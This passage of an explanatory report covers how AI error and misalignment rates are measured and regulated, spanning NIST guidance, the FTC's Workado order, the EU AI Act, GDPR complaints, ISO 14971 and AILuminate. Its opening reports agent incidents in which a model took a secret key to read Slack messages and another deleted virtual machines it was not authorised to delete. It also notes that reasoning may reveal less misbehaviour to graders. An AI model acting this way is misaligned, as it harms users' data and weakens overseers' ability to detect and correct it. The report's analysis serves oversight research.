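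In one severity-3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In an earlier case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran the deletion on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

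For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks by its own employees with both models.

| Tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3 | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |
| Severity 4 | None | None |

If OpenAI had published only a single misalignment rate, it would have been about 19.6% for Sol and 13.7% for Astra, a fall of 30%. Serious flags fell by 53%. A single rate would also barely have shown a rise in serious flags. If Astra's had doubled from 34 to 68, its overall rate would have risen only from 13.68% to 13.75%.

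Severity 3 on this scale still covers both uploading a few lines of unimportant code and deleting a company's only backup. Severity 4 depends on whether the behaviour is part of a plan, so a careless action that destroys a database would get a 3, while a small, harmless step in a deceptive plan would get a 4. That makes sense for a developer looking for signs of a scheming model, but a customer who wants to know how much damage an agent might do would need a separate grade for the size of the loss.

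The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the grader misses more misbehaviour, although deleting someone's files would be visible from the action alone.

### What outsiders can do with WildChat

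Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's simulation because it uses private conversations. OpenAI can't simply remove the names and release them, since someone who has described an unusual illness or a dispute at work could still be identifiable. Outsiders therefore have to trust the published rates or find other conversations to replay.

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers who built it gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better on a given problem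 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is better than one might expect from such old material. People who know that their conversations will be published probably ask fewer embarrassing or criminal questions. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% of them the user only said hello.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat to predict the rates of 19 problems in five OpenAI models. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell 10 violations per 100,000 from 50. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six problems most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Conversations from 2023 contain few long tasks with tools, so a model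 has little opportunity to misbehave in that way.

Their rates also include OpenAI's full set of safeguards, unlike those in the GPT-5.6 card, so readers shouldn't compare the two directly.

Companies generally don't publish a model's full reasoning, which is another obstacle for outsiders. A grader that sees only the final answer may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Williams and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning raised the average forecasting error for misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

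WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can use it to test models from different companies on the same conversations, which Mowshowitz's proposal for shared tests would also allow. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. An OpenAI judge might be biased towards other OpenAI models. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias they share. It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models in real use, because only those companies have the traffic needed to check.

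The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings form 55 pairs, and 53 of those pairs were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well under pressure, which would make an inexpensive public test a useful guide to serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, minor failures, such as following instructions badly, and so be a poor measure of the serious ones Petri was designed to find. They don't know which is right, but comparing the models on Petri's most serious failures alone would be a good way to find out.

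## Laws and standards on error rates in generative AI

OpenAI can forecast roughly how many replies in 100,000 its grader will flag, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. Regulators in the US and the European Union have mostly left that decision to companies. Their rules tend to require a company to set its own limit, or to have evidence for any number it advertises.

### NIST's voluntary thresholds

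NIST's main guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), is a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. It defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the model's earlier output, so it includes failures of both factuality and faithfulness. Because the definition mentions confidence, a wrong drug dose given with a caveat might not count, although a nurse could still act on it.

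NIST describes risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its example is a false summary of a patient's information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST sets no maximum error rate, but suggests that each organisation set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy a system. One hospital could allow a missing allergy in one summary out of 1,000 and another in one out of 100, and both would be following the guidance.

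Several of the other suggested actions would prevent mistakes described in earlier sections:

- Don't extrapolate from narrow tests, as a hospital would if it used AA-Omniscience to predict errors in patient summaries.
- Test under conditions similar to those in which people will use the system.
- Check the sources and citations in outputs, both before release and afterwards.
- Estimate the error in the measurement itself, and check that the metric captures what it is supposed to.
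- Keep a record of risks that can't be measured, with the reasons.

All of this is voluntary, and NIST can't penalise a company that ignores it. The agency called the science of AI measurement generally immature, which was a good reason not to set a national limit in 2024. That immaturity is also a reason to be wary of the limits organisations set for themselves.

### What a benchmark score estimates

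In January 2026, NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are tests that a program can run and grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the draft advises testers to publish confidence intervals and to document whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it. The draft also warns that benchmarks work less well for tasks that involve a person, such as a doctor correcting a draft note.

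*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Testers often publish one percentage without stating which they mean.

The difference affects the margin of error. Suppose a tester runs each of n questions k times. Let B be the variance in the model's chance of error from one question to another, and W the average variance between runs of the same question. The standard error of the score is then

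√(W/(nk)) for the questions in the test

√(B/n + W/(nk)) for all questions of that kind

Two hypothetical models each have an error rate of 4% on 1,000 questions, with ten runs per question. The first fails the same 40 questions on every run and no others. The second has a 4% chance of failing any question on any run.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Always fails the same 40 | Fails any question 4% of the time |
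|---|---|---|
| For these 1,000 questions | 0 | 0.2 |
| For similar questions | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first model will score exactly 4% every time the tester repeats the test. With 1,000 new questions, it could easily score from 2.8% to 5.2%, and only more questions would narrow that range. A law that set a 4% limit would have to specify which of these quantities the limit applied to.

Real results show a milder version of this pattern. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical arguments, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than they did each logical argument question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next.

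A hospital would probably prefer a model that always fails the same questions to one that fails unpredictably, because it could learn which questions those are and give them to a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents. The researchers tested 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They measured reliability by whether an agent behaved the same way each time, handled small changes and could predict its own failures. They call these results preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

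The Princeton researchers also asked NIST to recommend that testers report how severe failures are. In an accuracy score, an agent returning a result in the wrong format counts the same as an agent deleting a company's database. This objection does not depend on whether their reliability measurements are correct.

Later guidance gives testers more freedom but little help interpreting a rate. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published a guide for evaluators that builds on NIST's earlier draft (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover interpreting results or testing refusals, so it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether 99.53% harmless is good enough. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Comments on that draft closed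 on October 6.

The August draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), the risk consultant Marks considers this a strength. Marks expects auditors and executives to want a standard score anyway, and worries that a passing result would reassure managers who don't know what the test left out.

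### The FTC and the 98% claim

A US company that advertises an error or accuracy rate has a firmer legal duty than one that publishes none. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In 2025 it applied the ban to Workado, which had advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company lacked reliable evidence for the accuracy figure it advertised for its AI-text detector. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify academic writing, but customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. The FTC also alleges that in tests on non-academic text written by AI, the detector was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

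The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none on August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports.

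The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53% of the time, as long as it didn't advertise a higher figure. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies similarly regulates how the company explains its metrics but doesn't limit how many errors its summaries may contain.

Workado's 98% figure was for a program that classifies text rather than writing it, but a company that advertised a hallucination rate without evidence could face the same kind of complaint. Evidence for a number also has to match how customers use the product. A program that labelled every text as human would be 98% accurate on a collection in which 2% of the texts came from AI, even though it would detect none of them.

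In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. The proposal is mainly about companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards an aim other than accuracy, such as an ideological one. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* contrasts the proposal with the earlier cases about capability claims. Hallucinations would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*. The FTC took comments until July 31.

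### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a published rate. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and AI for screening job applicants or grading exams. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for their purpose, and their providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

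The Act doesn't specify a metric or a minimum. If a company sold a high-risk system whose clinical notes resembled those that Asgari and colleagues checked, it could correctly declare that the transcript supported 98.5% of the sentences in its notes. But that figure would leave out omissions, which made up 77% of the major errors in that study.

The EU AI Act requires providers to consider the severity of harm, but they don't have to include it in the accuracy figure they declare. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The instructions for use must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or endanger health. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to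 stay aware of automation bias.

The EU has postponed these duties because the detailed standards weren't ready. Most were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on new start dates of December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

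The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the standards, including one on accuracy and robustness, and missed their original deadline of April 2025. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The accuracy standard could therefore matter more in practice than the word "appropriate" in the law. If the standard lets companies choose any reasonable metric, buyers will still have trouble comparing products.

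A general chatbot isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act just because people ask it medical questions, so Article 15 doesn't require OpenAI to declare a hallucination rate for ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2025, separate rules have required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Under these rules, providers of the most capable models must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. Their documentation must describe evaluation results, metrics and limitations, but the Act doesn't set a maximum share of false or harmful answers.

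### One false statement about one person

European data-protection law protects each person separately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. This duty still applies when a model writes something false about someone, even if the model's average error rate is low.

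The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data-protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. The complaint is about what the company must do once somebody points out an error of this kind, which models are prone to make.

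A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. A man with no criminal record had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The reply also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more believable to a neighbour or an employer.

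Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions about private individuals, and one answer in 100,000 falsely accuses somebody of a serious crime. The developer could report a rate of 0.001%, as low as the one Pieces advertised, but up to 100 people would have been falsely accused. The low rate would not reduce the harm to any of them.

The GDPR requires reasonable steps, so a false sentence about a person doesn't necessarily justify a fine. People disagree about what is reasonable when a developer can't look up and edit a single fact in a model as they could in a database. Web search can replace a false answer with a true one. A filter can stop the model from discussing the person at all, but it also blocks accurate information and could affect other people with the same name.

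### Medical devices: probability and severity

Makers of medical devices have long had to deal with rare but dangerous failures. Their main standard for this, ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It was written for devices of every kind, including software, and its method would be the same for an AI scribe as for an infusion pump.

The manufacturer starts from the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt somebody. It estimates a probability in two parts:

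probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, for example that a patient is about to receive a wrong dose. P₂ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The invented figures below are for two errors in notes drafted by a scribe.

| | Wrong appointment date | Tenfold dose of a blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Error, per note | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
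| Errors that nobody corrects | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| P₁, per note | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| P₂ | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Probability of harm, per note | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Severity | Inconvenience | Possible death |

In a million notes, the scribe would cause about 500 inconveniences and five potentially fatal overdoses. The date error makes up 99% of the combined error rate, but ISO 14971 would require the manufacturer to judge each risk against its own criteria, and the manufacturer would probably have to reduce the risk of overdoses first.

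The standard also ranks the ways to reduce risk. A manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures such as an automatic dose check, and only then rely on warnings such as a notice that "AI can make mistakes." The manufacturer then evaluates the remaining risk and must keep collecting information once the product is in use.

ISO 14971 leaves each manufacturer to set the maximum acceptable risk under its own policy, taking account of regulations and the state of the art. When a product is new, estimates of the probability of harm can be little more than guesses. If a manufacturer can't estimate a probability, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and take those into account. That is sensible for a language model, whose worst failures may be too rare for any test to find, but two manufacturers could still reach different conclusions about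 the same model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises ISO 14971 and, like that standard, sets no general limit on hallucinations. It classifies devices by intended use and risk, and riskier devices generally need stronger evidence. In November 2024, an FDA advisory committee discussed concerns about generative AI devices, including hallucination. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups, and assess the risk that users misunderstand the output.

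The FDA does not review some of the software in this field because the definition of a medical device in US law excludes certain record-keeping programs and some decision-support software whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside the rules, even though a false allergy in a note could affect treatment. The exclusion for decision support also relies on doctors checking the reasoning when they can, and the mammogram experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will.

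### AILuminate: grades based on a share of responses

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. It gives chatbots a safety grade based on the share of their responses that break its rules. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers twelve hazards in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (such as chemical or nuclear ones)
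- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, and intellectual property
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law and finance

The official test uses about 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. A group of AI models evaluates the responses. A chatbot's grade depends mostly on how its rate of harmful responses compares with a reference rate, which MLCommons derived from two fairly small, openly available models.

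| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference rate were 2%, a chatbot that broke the rules in 1.5% of its responses would be rated "good". If MLCommons then switched to better reference models with a rate of 0.4%, the same chatbot would be rated "poor". The grades below "excellent", which is the only one with a fixed threshold, therefore show how a chatbot compares with others of its time.

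Unlike a risk estimate under ISO 14971, the MLCommons grade doesn't depend on how severe a violation is. A chatbot tested on 12,000 prompts can give up to 11 violating responses and still be graded "excellent", even if all 11 helped with a chemical weapon. MLCommons also publishes grades by hazard, which would reveal most differences in severity. But with about 1,000 prompts per hazard, even finding no violations shows only that the rate for that hazard is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three, which isn't enough to establish a rate below 0.1%.

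MLCommons acknowledges several of these limits. Version 1.0 of its benchmark tests single prompts rather than conversations, the prompts were written for the test instead of coming from users, and the graders make mistakes. MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't prove a chatbot safe. The benchmark also doesn't measure over-refusal.

Unlike ISO 14971, AILuminate lets outsiders compare products. A manufacturer's risk file is usually confidential and contains many of the manufacturer's own judgements, while AILuminate gives every chatbot the same kind of test. A buyer could use the grades to exclude chatbots that do badly, then ask the makers of the rest for a risk analysis of the intended use.

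### Should the law set a maximum error rate?

The instruments differ in what they require, but none of them sets a general legal maximum for false or harmful answers.

| | Does it require a rate? | Who sets the limit? | Does severity count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | No, it is voluntary | Each organisation | Yes |
| Workado order | No, but claims need evidence | Nobody | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, accuracy levels | The provider, within "appropriate" | Yes, in managing risks |
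| GDPR | No | Not applicable, as each person is protected | It can affect what is reasonable |
| ISO 14971 | Yes, a probability of harm where possible | The manufacturer | Yes |
| AILuminate | Yes, for its grades | MLCommons | Only through the choice of hazards |

The first argument for a legal maximum is that the people harmed don't choose the risk. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's scribe, and the man in Norway hadn't agreed to a 0.001% risk of being called a murderer. If each company picks its own threshold, the one that picks the loosest can release first. Buyers can't easily correct this, because a hospital would need to check hundreds of thousands of summaries to verify a very low rate, but a regulator could do the testing once for everybody.

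Aviation shows that numerical limits can work. Under US guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, while less serious failures may happen more often. The Princeton researchers cite aviation's reliability targets as a model for AI. Because these targets depend on severity, they support setting separate limits for different harms.

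The most practical objection to a single limit is that companies could meet it by choosing easier tests. The invented model in the section on rare facts had an overall error rate of 2.95%, so it would exceed a legal limit of 2%. If the developer cut rare questions from 5% of the test to 2%, the rate would fall to 1.78% and the same model would pass, though it would be no safer for people with rare diseases or obscure legal problems.

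A company could also comply by making its model decline more questions. More caution would often be good, particularly about drug doses. But in the NOHARM study, an imaginary adviser that only reassured patients had more potential to cause severe harm than any real model. A law that counted only false statements could push developers towards that kind of system. It would also favour a system with few errors over a safer one whose errors are frequent but trivial.

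In the US, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposed policy statement would violate the First Amendment by having the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The law firm ZwillGen objects in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the proposal misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system. Both criticisms concern undisclosed steering, not a maximum error rate, but they would be at least as strong against a law that fixed the acceptable share of false answers on every subject. They seem much weaker against a limit on wrong doses in a medical product, where the record provides a clear answer and regulators already judge safety.

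These objections are convincing against a single maximum error rate for all generative AI, but a regulator could still set narrow limits on a particular error in a particular use, tested on cases that it chooses and keeps secret. For example, it could require that fewer than one hospital summary in 1,000 omit a recorded drug allergy. About 3,000 independent summaries with no such omission would support a claim that a system meets this limit, provided the reviewers would have caught any omission. The regulator would have to count separately the records that the system declined to summarise, so that a company couldn't pass by having its system decline the difficult ones.
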